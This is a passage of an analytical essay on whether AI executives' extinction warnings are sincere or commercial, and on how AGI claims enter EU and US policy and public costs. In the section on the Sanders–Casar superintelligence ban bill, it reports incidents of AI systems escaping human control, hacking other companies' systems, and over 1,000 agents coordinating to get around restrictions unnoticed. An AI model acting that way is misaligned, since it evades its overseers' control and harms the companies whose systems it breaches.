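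Alexander is less careful with his individual examples. He presents Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as unaffiliated with any major AI company, just after explaining that Hinton left a job at Google to give his warning. Christiano, Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo all used to work at AI companies too. Their warnings still deserve weight because some of them risked a lot of money. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

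Former employees who aren't worried seldom make the news, so a list of worried ones can't show how common their worry is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

### Warnings from before the companies existed

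Alexander's evidence about Amodei goes back to 27 October 2013, when Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about it. Amodei didn't work in technology then. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. The slowdown he proposed in 2026 is recognisably the same idea.

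Altman also gave his warning early. In a February 2015 blog post, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

This record is strong evidence that Amodei and Altman did not invent the danger to sell a product, but weaker evidence about their motives now. A company has reason to publicise whichever of its leader's beliefs help it. Amodei could have sincerely held the same opinion since 2013, while its usefulness to Anthropic determined how often and in what form the public heard it. Altman's warning was useful almost at once, because OpenAI's founders presented OpenAI as a safer place to develop a dangerous technology, which helped them attract researchers and donors.

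The early warnings were also much less specific. A belief in 2013 that superintelligence might one day destroy humanity doesn't support the later prediction that a swarm of agents could seize the internet by 2027.

One of Alexander's own stories shows how sincere and commercial motives can coexist in a company. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body to prevent an arms race. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. At such a company, a warning might come from someone like Amodei and still need approval from someone like Brockman.

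A better test of a leader's present motives is whether they keep giving the warning when it puts them at a disadvantage. Amodei's essay meets this test only partly. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but not to slowing down alone. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

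The timing of Amodei's change of mind is ambiguous too. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. But Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead of it in September 2026, when a slowdown would have helped to preserve its lead. Altman and Musk responded favourably although their companies were behind, which counts somewhat against the idea that only the leader could want a slowdown. However, a favourable response commits them to very little until somebody proposes a date and a limit.

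### Would the supposed plot be bad business?

Alexander is probably right to doubt that warnings of danger are a form of advertising. Most industries with dangerous products play down the danger. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry, which knows a great deal about catastrophic risk, never tried to benefit from exaggerating it. Kayser-Bril takes this to show how cunning AI companies are, but it could equally show that frightening people is a poor way to sell things.

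Investors might react differently from customers, because a small chance of owning a share of superintelligence could be worth a lot to them. Coxon and Amodei gave their warnings about two months before Anthropic went public. The warnings evidently didn't ruin the share sale, so they weren't as disastrous for business as Alexander's argument suggests. They may not have helped either, since investors could have bought shares just because of Anthropic's revenue.

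Alexander's argument about bad business is least convincing for regulatory capture, because a large company can easily gain from a rule that costs its rivals proportionally more. But the rule has to apply to those rivals. Amodei addressed his first step to "each frontier AI company", so it would bind OpenAI and Google, which can afford it, but not a small startup that isn't training the most advanced models.

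Rules can also favour large companies without anyone planning it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer companies. If that is true, the effect matters to the public whether or not Amodei is sincere. Karpf doesn't allege the "plot" in Alexander's title, and even Kayser-Bril thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked than agreed on it in a secret meeting.

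### Whether stories of extinction distract people

The distraction theory makes the testable prediction that people who read about extinction will care less about the harm AI does today. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made the underlying complaint when it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers ran them between February and June 2024, the first and third in the United States and the second in both the US and Britain. They assigned participants to a control group that read nothing or to one of three groups that each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were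 about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be. The extinction headlines had these effects:

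| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | Up 0.28 | Not reported | Up 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | Up 0.18 | Not reported | Up 0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | Not reported | Up 0.36, not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |
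| Seriousness of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | Not reported | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many, a few will look significant by chance, so the table shows significance after their correction for multiple tests. The only result that supports the distraction theory is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and didn't recur in the larger Study 3. In every group, people thought immediate harm from AI was more likely than existential harm, and that AI was more capable of causing it.

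This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop worrying about bias or job losses. The paper's title slightly overstates its results, which show no consistent sign of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" draw attention away from present problems.

The larger difficulty is that a participant can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on one can't spend the same morning on the other. The participants also gave their ratings after reading five headlines, not after years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show how institutions set their agendas,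 spend research money and direct regulators' attention.

Critics who call these warnings a distraction usually have legislators in mind. The UK's House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Kayser-Bril points out that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 discussed AI risks without mentioning the collapse of society, and that von der Leyen was repeating the extinction warning by September 2023. This shows that extinction joined the political agenda, but to show distraction, Kayser-Bril would also need evidence that discrimination or deepfakes received less attention as a result.

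Coxon's post was sudden and reached millions of people, so a researcher could look for that evidence now by counting the parliamentary questions and hearings about present harms in the months before and after it.

Extinction may also be a poor subject for a company that wants to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns based on it haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. But they wrote before the events of September 2026, and public mobilisation isn't the same as attention from legislators.

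### Opponents who believe the warnings

Some of the companies' fiercest critics think the danger is real and object that the companies are creating it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the principle that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop. "SURA" stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which is roughly what Coxon did. Alexander opposes making it the main strategy, because he wants the more careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safer.

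In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is uneasy with that plan. He thinks it is much the same as an openly nationalist race for AI, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side build the dangerous technology first. He says that anyone who hears what these companies believe, and sees them continue at full speed, will naturally wonder if they are a "death cult".

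Coxon and Hubinger suggest that people inside AI companies are frightened but keep building AI because they expect a less careful rival to take over if they stop. Continuing to build is therefore weak evidence for the cynical view that the companies don't believe their own warnings. It is better evidence that competitive pressure outweighs their fear, which ought to worry anyone who thinks the fear is justified.

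On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

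The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and they disagreed about extinction. One of them, the psychologist Steven Pinker, has long doubted that AI threatens humanity's existence. But many of the others plainly think it might, and they had no shares to promote by saying so. The theory that warnings are a sales tactic can't account for them, but Vinsel's original idea could, since outside critics can spread a company's exaggerations without gaining anything.

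## How claims about AGI enter public policy

The critics' fifth premise is that governments act on claims about AGI and that the public pays. Shrishak and Birhane call this "policymaking by speculation". Politicians say many things that have no effect on what they decide, so a mention of AGI in a speech or an official plan isn't enough to prove the charge. Three questions help to test it:

1. Did the people making the decision cite a claim about AGI?
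2. Did they use it to justify spending money or making a rule?
3. Would they have decided differently without it?

A decision is speculative policymaking if the answer to all three questions is yes and nobody had properly supported the claim. Von der Leyen's budget speech does not meet this test because it contained a claim but no particular decision. Whether a decision would have differed without the claim is always partly a guess, but it helps to know whether officials chose the policy before they mentioned AGI and whether their other reasons were good enough alone.

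Six other cases give mixed answers:

| Case | Was there a claim about AGI? | Did it justify money or a rule? | Would the decision have differed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU plan for up to five giant AI data centres (2025) | Yes | Partly | Perhaps in size |
| EU policy of putting "AI first" (2025) | Not as the main reason | No | Probably not |
| German digital minister's speech (2025) | A similar one, that machines surpass human intelligence | Not for any known measure | No sign of it |
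| EU research commissioner's speech (2025) | No, it was about patents | It helped to promote a research strategy | Very unlikely |
| US commission's call for a national AGI programme (2024) | Yes | Yes, but only as a recommendation | Yes |
| US bill to ban superintelligence (2026) | Yes, about danger more than dates | It would justify a ban | Partly |

### The EU's gigafactories

Shrishak and Birhane's main example is the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). The EU already had a network of "AI Factories", which give researchers and startups access to supercomputers with up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. The plan proposed up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 processors each. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for them by combining private investment with public grants and guarantees.

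In its argument for the gigafactories, the Commission says it expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". It cites no source. Companies have released several generations of models since April 2025, so it should be possible to check the prediction by now, but "towards" is so vague that the prediction is almost impossible to refute.

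The Commission therefore cited a claim about AGI to argue for spending it had already decided on. Von der Leyen had announced the €20 billion in Paris two months earlier, and the Commission had promised the gigafactories in the Competitiveness Compass, its economic strategy of January 2025. *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan* (Torchio, 2025) traces the plan back further, to a package of AI measures from January 2024 and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. The reasons the Commission gives in a factsheet are productivity, security and sovereignty, none of which requires AGI.

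The timing doesn't fully rule out that AGI claims influenced the Commission, because von der Leyen mentioned in the same Paris speech that "some expect" AI to approach human reasoning within a year. The size of the gigafactories is also suspicious, because the Commission wants them to train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far more than a small company needs to use AI. Expectations of AGI may have affected how large the Commission wanted the gigafactories to be, even if it would have built something similar anyway.

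A year later the European Commission counted 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. This suggests that companies see a use for gigafactories, though an expression of interest is easy to submit and the subsidies presumably attracted some of the bidders.

### "AI first"

In October 2025 the Commission published a second plan, focused on using AI rather than building it. Shrishak and Birhane complain that it "imposes AI" on people "regardless of merit" through an "AI first" policy, under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions.

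"Imposes" is too strong a word for the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), in which companies and public bodies "are encouraged" to adopt the policy while "evaluating its potential benefits and risks". Nobody faces a penalty for choosing a tool that doesn't use AI. The complaint has some basis, though, because a junior official might still feel some pressure to choose AI when the Commission recommends it and is putting around €1 billion into the strategy.

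The Commission's main reasons are that only 13.5% of EU businesses use AI and that Europe depends too much on foreign technology. Its case would be the same if AGI were a century away, and companies that sell AI would gain just as much from the policy. A critic can reasonably doubt that more AI would make these businesses more productive, but that would be a dispute about existing products. Bitkom's *EU aims to make "AI first" a guiding principle* (2025), a statement from Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the policy on the day it came out.

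The strategy is more speculative about defence. The Commission cites "the expectation that frontier models have potential to deliver strategic and military superiority", without naming anyone who expects this. Yet the measures it then proposes, such as better battlefield information and secure computing for the armed forces, could be useful with today's AI.

### A German minister

Shrishak and Birhane also quote Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who said that "machines surpass humans in what previously made us unique: our intelligence". They object that he gave no evidence and that he endorsed Jensen Huang in the same speech. Wildberger's claim was about what AI could already do. In 2025, AI was better than people at some mental tasks but far worse at others, so his unqualified claim was false.

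The day after his critics' article appeared, Wildberger made a softer claim. In *Eröffnungsrede beim Gipfel zur Europäischen Digitalen Souveränität*, Wildberger (2025) told a summit in Berlin that "machines begin to rival what has made us unique: our intelligence". This is much easier to defend, but there is no sign that he was responding to the article.

It is hard to find a decision that depended on either version. In a speech in Gdańsk, *Digital Summit 2025 in Danzig*, Wildberger argued for gigafactories without making any claim about human-level AI. He said Europe needed its own computing capacity to remain independent. He gave the same reason for Germany's data-centre strategy in April 2026, describing it as a matter of digital sovereignty, not server halls, according to a German federal government bulletin (Bundesregierung, 2026).

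### A statistic from a university

On 25 September 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said that in materials science "AI could drive patent filings up by almost 40%". Science|Business traced the figure to a likely source, a preprint that MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers had posted in December 2024. He reported that scientists at a company discovered 44% more materials with AI's help and filed 39% more patents. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had praised the work.

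In May 2025, four months before the speech, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The preprint was no longer available from the repository when Zaharieva spoke. None of the materials scientists that Science|Business contacted could name another possible source for her claim. A Commission spokesperson didn't deny the connection and pointed to an article in *Nature*, which doesn't mention AI's effect on patents.

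Zaharieva made the claim shortly before the launch of a strategy for AI in science. The EU had set aside nearly €100 million for such projects in 2026 and 2027, and would almost certainly have funded them without the statistic. The failure is still bad, because a search for the paper's title would have revealed the problem within minutes.

This case suggests that the Commission's mistake went beyond trusting people with something to sell, since Toner-Rodgers had no AI company. Discounting financially interested sources would not have excluded the figure, and relying on academics would have favoured it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues more generally that some AI hype begins among researchers, through flawed tests, poor data and occasionally deception. The signatories of the open letter asked the Commission to seek "impartial" evidence, but the Commission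 also needs someone to check the quality of that evidence.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The clearest example of speculative policymaking is a recommendation made in November 2024 by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". It also recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for AI in defence supplies.

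A programme to acquire AGI makes sense only if AGI is possible fairly soon, so this recommendation depended on a forecast that it was. The companies that would have received the contracts had been promoting that forecast. The recommendation also depended on the belief that China was racing to acquire AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the report that month and found very little evidence in it of such a race.

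A few months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had argued in a book-length essay that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that the first country to reach superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on this idea, and warned that leaders who believed it "could potentially rationalize almost anything". If AGI is three years away, a government might nationalise AI companies or exclude foreign researchers, but with another ten years it could invest in safety research and build trust with China.

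Kannegieter's point about policy holds up much better than his technical objections, because it concerns what people do when they believe AGI is near, whether or not they are right. The technical objections have aged badly, including his claim that language models can't reason, which he based partly on a best score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles, against a human average of 84%.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the programme aims to speed up scientific research with AI, which could be worthwhile even without AGI.

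### The bill to ban superintelligence

Claims about powerful AI can also lead to proposals that AI companies would oppose. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

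Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies mostly on recent events. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. More than 1,000 agents at OpenAI had coordinated to get around restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders also cited company leaders who admitted, against their own commercial interest, that they don't fully understand the technology.

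Sanders and Casar could justify a temporary pause from those incidents alone. To justify a permanent ban on superintelligence, they would also have to claim that someone might build it, but not that this will happen by a particular date. Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), relied more directly on the industry's warnings. The draft's first finding is that "leading experts and industry leaders have warned about catastrophic consequences" from AI, and the bill would use that warning to justify stopping the construction of data centres.

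The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's proposed *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a serious problem. It includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI, and on a generous reading the best models of 2026 already qualify. The announcement instead describes the ban as covering systems that "surpass human intelligence". The difference matters because an engineer could go to prison for up to 20 years for breaking this law.

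### Lobbyists, advisers and rivals

None of the European cases shows a company leader dictating a policy. Claims can reach governments in less direct ways.

Lobbying is one way claims about AGI enter public policy. According to its federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. In Brussels, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying, a third more than two years earlier. These totals cover many issues, including copyright and energy. They are evidence of access, but they don't show how often lobbyists mentioned AGI or whether policymakers paid attention.

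AI companies don't all lobby for the same policies. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in AI. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which questions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews show what well-placed observers believe, but they can't show how much the companies' influence changed any law. Still, AGI claims could work as agenda-setting,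 because a minister who spends a meeting on how to win the race to AGI has less time to ask whether the tax office's current chatbot works.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that AI companies and defence contractors can both sell more by warning that China or Russia might reach superintelligence first. He compares this to the debate about cyberattacks, where officials and companies exaggerated the threat of catastrophic war and paid less attention to ordinary espionage. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", a claim at least as hard to support as the forecasts he criticises.

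Some people with interests in the industry advise governments directly. Eric Schmidt chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence while he was investing in AI companies. Jacob Helberg sat on the commission that proposed the AGI programme while he was advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the US military. In Germany, heise online's *Germany wants to lead in AI* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz met Huang and agreed on an Nvidia investment in German computing infrastructure. Governments need to talk to people who understand the technology, but many of those people own shares in the companies that develop it, and the usual remedy is for governments to have enough experts of their own.

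The EU now has staff who could check companies' claims about AGI. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that the office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. From August 2026, the office could require companies to give it information and, where necessary, access to their models. That evidence would be a better source for the next speech about AGI than three chief executives' remarks, although 40 people is a small team for checking several of the world's richest companies.

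Fear of rivals may be the most powerful influence on policy, and it doesn't depend on claims about AGI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by stating that the "United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI industry will gain economic and military benefits. A month earlier, Huang had warned in Paris that Europe risked falling behind (Adamson and Chan, 2025, *Nvidia chief calls AI 'the greatest equalizer'*). Huang gains if Europe buys more chips to catch up, but a European minister could reach the same conclusion from the White House's plan.

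Claims can also gain authority as institutions repeat them. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* opens with von der Leyen's budget remark and the AGI sentence from the AI Continent plan, and cites them as signs that the expectation of AGI is "increasingly taking hold". Von der Leyen's remark came from three company leaders, so part of this apparent spread is the repetition of one small group's opinion. The report later reviews the forecasts and the technical evidence separately, but an official who reads only the introduction could easily count the same opinion twice.

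### When the industry's goal becomes the government's

Salvaggio co-wrote the paper on the six "traps" of AGI with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), he worries less about governments believing a particular date for AGI than about governments adopting AGI as their own goal. He suggests that a politician with several difficult problems and no obvious solutions will naturally want a single machine that is supposed to solve them all. The government then puts off decisions it could make now, much as Eric Schmidt would leave the climate to AGI.

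Salvaggio's best evidence is the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's former special adviser on AI. During the interview, the definition of AGI shifted from a system that could do "basically anything" a person can do at a computer to merely "extraordinarily capable" AI, and then to something that could replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio observes that a calculator would meet the last definition. It is worrying that someone who had advised a president on AI couldn't settle on a definition, though what he said in an interview isn't government policy.

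Salvaggio also cites the AAAI survey, in which 77% of respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This question bears on what governments should aim for, unlike the survey's question about scaling. A researcher could expect AGI in 2028 and still think a government shouldn't try to build it.

It is useful to distinguish expecting AGI from wanting it because both can appear in the same document. A government can prepare for AGI without wanting it, just as it can build flood defences without wanting floods. But the American commission wanted the government to acquire AGI, which is what Salvaggio fears. The EU's plan comes close to this in a passage about helping companies to grow, where the European Commission describes advancing AI "towards Artificial General Intelligence" as something Europe should fund.

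Salvaggio recommends that policymakers demand specific goals, draw on several fields and consult the people whom a technology will affect, such as trade unions. This is sensible advice for a ministry choosing what to fund, but less helpful to a finance minister deciding whether to prepare for AGI that somebody else may build.

### Planning for several futures

The Commission's spokesperson defended von der Leyen by saying that governments must prepare for different scenarios. This is true, but any scheme can look prudent if a minister imagines the right future. A simple rule makes the reply testable. If a programme costs $C$ and would be worth $B$ if AGI arrived in time, and $p$ is the chance of that, a government should go ahead only if

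$$pB > C$$

Suppose a programme costs €20 billion and would be worth €100 billion if AGI arrived by 2030, but nothing otherwise. It breaks even at a 20% chance of AGI by then. If the cost rises to €40 billion, it needs a 40% chance. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for the gigafactories.

The decision then depends heavily on whose forecast the government uses:

| Forecast | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Spend €20 billion? | Spend €40 billion? |
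|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | About zero | No | No |
| LEAP's median expert, spring 2026 | Under 20%, which is roughly the chance by 2039 | No | No |
| A reader who mistakes LEAP's 23% for "rapid" progress for the chance of AGI | 23% | Yes | No |
| Shane Legg, for "minimal AGI" | At least 50%, since he gives 50% by 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Presumably over 50%, since he expects it within three years | Yes | Yes |

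A minister who listened to Legg or Hassabis would approve both versions of the programme, and one who listened to the expert panel would reject both. The minister could waste a lot of money by acting on an unsupported forecast, or lose a valuable opportunity by dismissing a forecast without good reason. Legg's figure would also be the wrong one to use if the €100 billion would come from AI that can do nearly every desk job, because his definition of AGI describes a much less capable system.

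Most real programmes would be worth something without AGI. If that value is $B_0$, the chance needed to break even falls to

$$p = \frac{C - B_0}{B - B_0}$$

With $B_0$ at €15 billion, the €20 billion programme needs only about a 6% chance of AGI to break even. If hospitals, manufacturers and universities would get €20 billion of use from the computers anyway, it breaks even regardless of the AGI forecast. That is the Commission's best defence of its gigafactories. It would be more convincing if the Commission published an estimate of the gigafactories' value without AGI, which critics could then check.

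The rule is easy to abuse. An advocate who claims that AGI would bring Europe €10 trillion needs only a 0.2% chance to justify the €20 billion, and company leaders can exaggerate the benefits as freely as the predicted dates. The cost should also include what the government could otherwise have done with the money, because a project that breaks even on paper can still be a worse choice than repairing the electricity grid.

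Cheap preparation is much easier to justify. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* recommends that the Commission's president order a report on preparedness, modelled on Draghi's, before the EU commits to particular measures. If such a report cost €5 million and would prevent €1 billion of mistakes if AGI arrived by 2030, a 0.5% chance of AGI by then would be enough to justify the cost. Sceptics and believers could both vote for it, provided its writers were free to conclude that some expensive preparations should wait.

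The same reasoning applies to bans. A pause on advanced AI is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it delays. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely by 2030 could therefore support a huge public investment if they expect a cure for cancer, or the bill that Sanders and Casar proposed if they expect a catastrophe.

### Institutions that can cope either way

Some researchers would prefer governments to focus on measures that depend less on when AGI arrives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation, STABL, and explain the view behind it. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves.

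Their position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. In the new piece they sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. They write that many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and oppose helpful changes such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

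Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Company leaders promise that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly every disease, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials but think governments should look for ways to speed up testing without making it less safe. A health ministry could start now, and patients would benefit even if AI never got better at designing drugs, because slow trials also delay the drugs that people design.

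They also want governments to spend more effort on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They argue that making each model behave well can't be enough because highly capable models will be widely available. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) similarly argues that resilience and risk management belong at the centre of a competitive national AI strategy.

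This approach still involves a forecast, because if AI began to improve itself as fast as some company leaders expect, governments might not have time to reform a medical regulator, let alone most of their institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously enough to test for it. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. The team also has an interest in the result, since their new organisation studies bottlenecks and will find it easier to raise money if bottlenecks turn out to be important. Their essay doesn't estimate what the reforms would cost, so a finance ministry would have to do that before comparing them with a gigafactory.

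## What the public pays

The cost of AGI claims is only the extra amount the public spends or loses because somebody believed them. Governments would buy chatbots and data centres would use electricity even if nobody had predicted AGI, because people find today's AI useful. Counting the whole cost of AI makes the critics' case look much stronger than it is.

### The critics' own figures

Shrishak and Birhane begin with GPT@EC, the Commission's in-house AI tool, which they put at about €7 million over three years. That is about €73 a year for each of roughly 32,000 staff. Whether this is good value depends on how much time the tool saves now, not on AGI.

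They add nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services from 2020 to 2024. GPT@EC runs on these contracts, but ChatGPT came out almost three years into that five-year period, and the Commission needed cloud services for its ordinary computing anyway.

The EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years is more relevant, because it is part of the AI Continent plan, which mentions a leap towards AGI. But companies also want data centres for cloud storage and today's AI, and private investors would pay for most of them.

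Shrishak and Birhane also point out that data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The share reached 23% in 2025, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. But it had already risen from 5% in 2015 to 18% in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that year. Irish data centres used more than two-thirds as much electricity in 2022 as in 2025, so claims that company leaders made in 2025 can't explain most of the 2025 total. Growth in their electricity use has slowed, from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025, but this doesn't show that demand is weak, because the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin.

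### Gigafactories and tax breaks

The EU's gigafactories have a better documented connection to AGI. The Commission first proposed five, and in July 2026 the EU offered €10 billion of public funding for seven (Associated Press, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026), or about €22 for each person in the EU. EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU body that buys supercomputers, expects private investors to add more than €20 billion.

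The public money is meant to make governments an "anchor customer" that promises to buy computing time, so that investors will risk building the rest. Universities and hospitals get useful computing time for the money if the gigafactories are busy, but if they aren't, taxpayers have bought time that nobody needs.

So far the public has paid very little. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion was firmly committed at the launch. On 5 November the organisers extended the deadline for bids, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists dates in December 2026 and February 2027. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, each of the three largest projects can receive up to €200 million from the EU at first and €800 million later, and member states match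 both amounts.

The EU had decided to build gigafactories before it used AGI as an argument for them, so AGI claims can explain at most an increase in the programme's size. If the claims made the programme a quarter larger than it would otherwise have been, they would cost the public €2 billion of the €10 billion.

American states subsidise data centres mainly through tax exemptions. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, exempts their equipment from sales tax. The state's legislative auditors put the industry's saving at $928 million in the year to June 2023. Texas raised its estimate of the 2025 cost of its own exemption from $130 million to $1 billion, according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies. Other taxpayers have to make up the lost revenue or accept fewer public services.

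Virginia has offered its exemption since about 2010, so AGI claims can't have caused it. The claims could still raise its cost by leading companies to buy more equipment, especially AI chips, which are very expensive. Virginia would not necessarily collect the full amount if it ended the exemption, since some companies would build elsewhere. But when states outbid one another for the same data centre, the country as a whole mostly gives money away.

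### One region's power bills

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for about 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, DC. In capacity auctions, normally held three years ahead, it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Every plant gets the same price, so a small increase in expected demand can raise the payments to all of them. In the auction for 2026/27, large new customers, most of them data centres, increased the capacity PJM bought by 0.7% and the total cost by 82%, according to PJM's independent market monitor. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), published by New Jersey's utility regulator, includes these figures.

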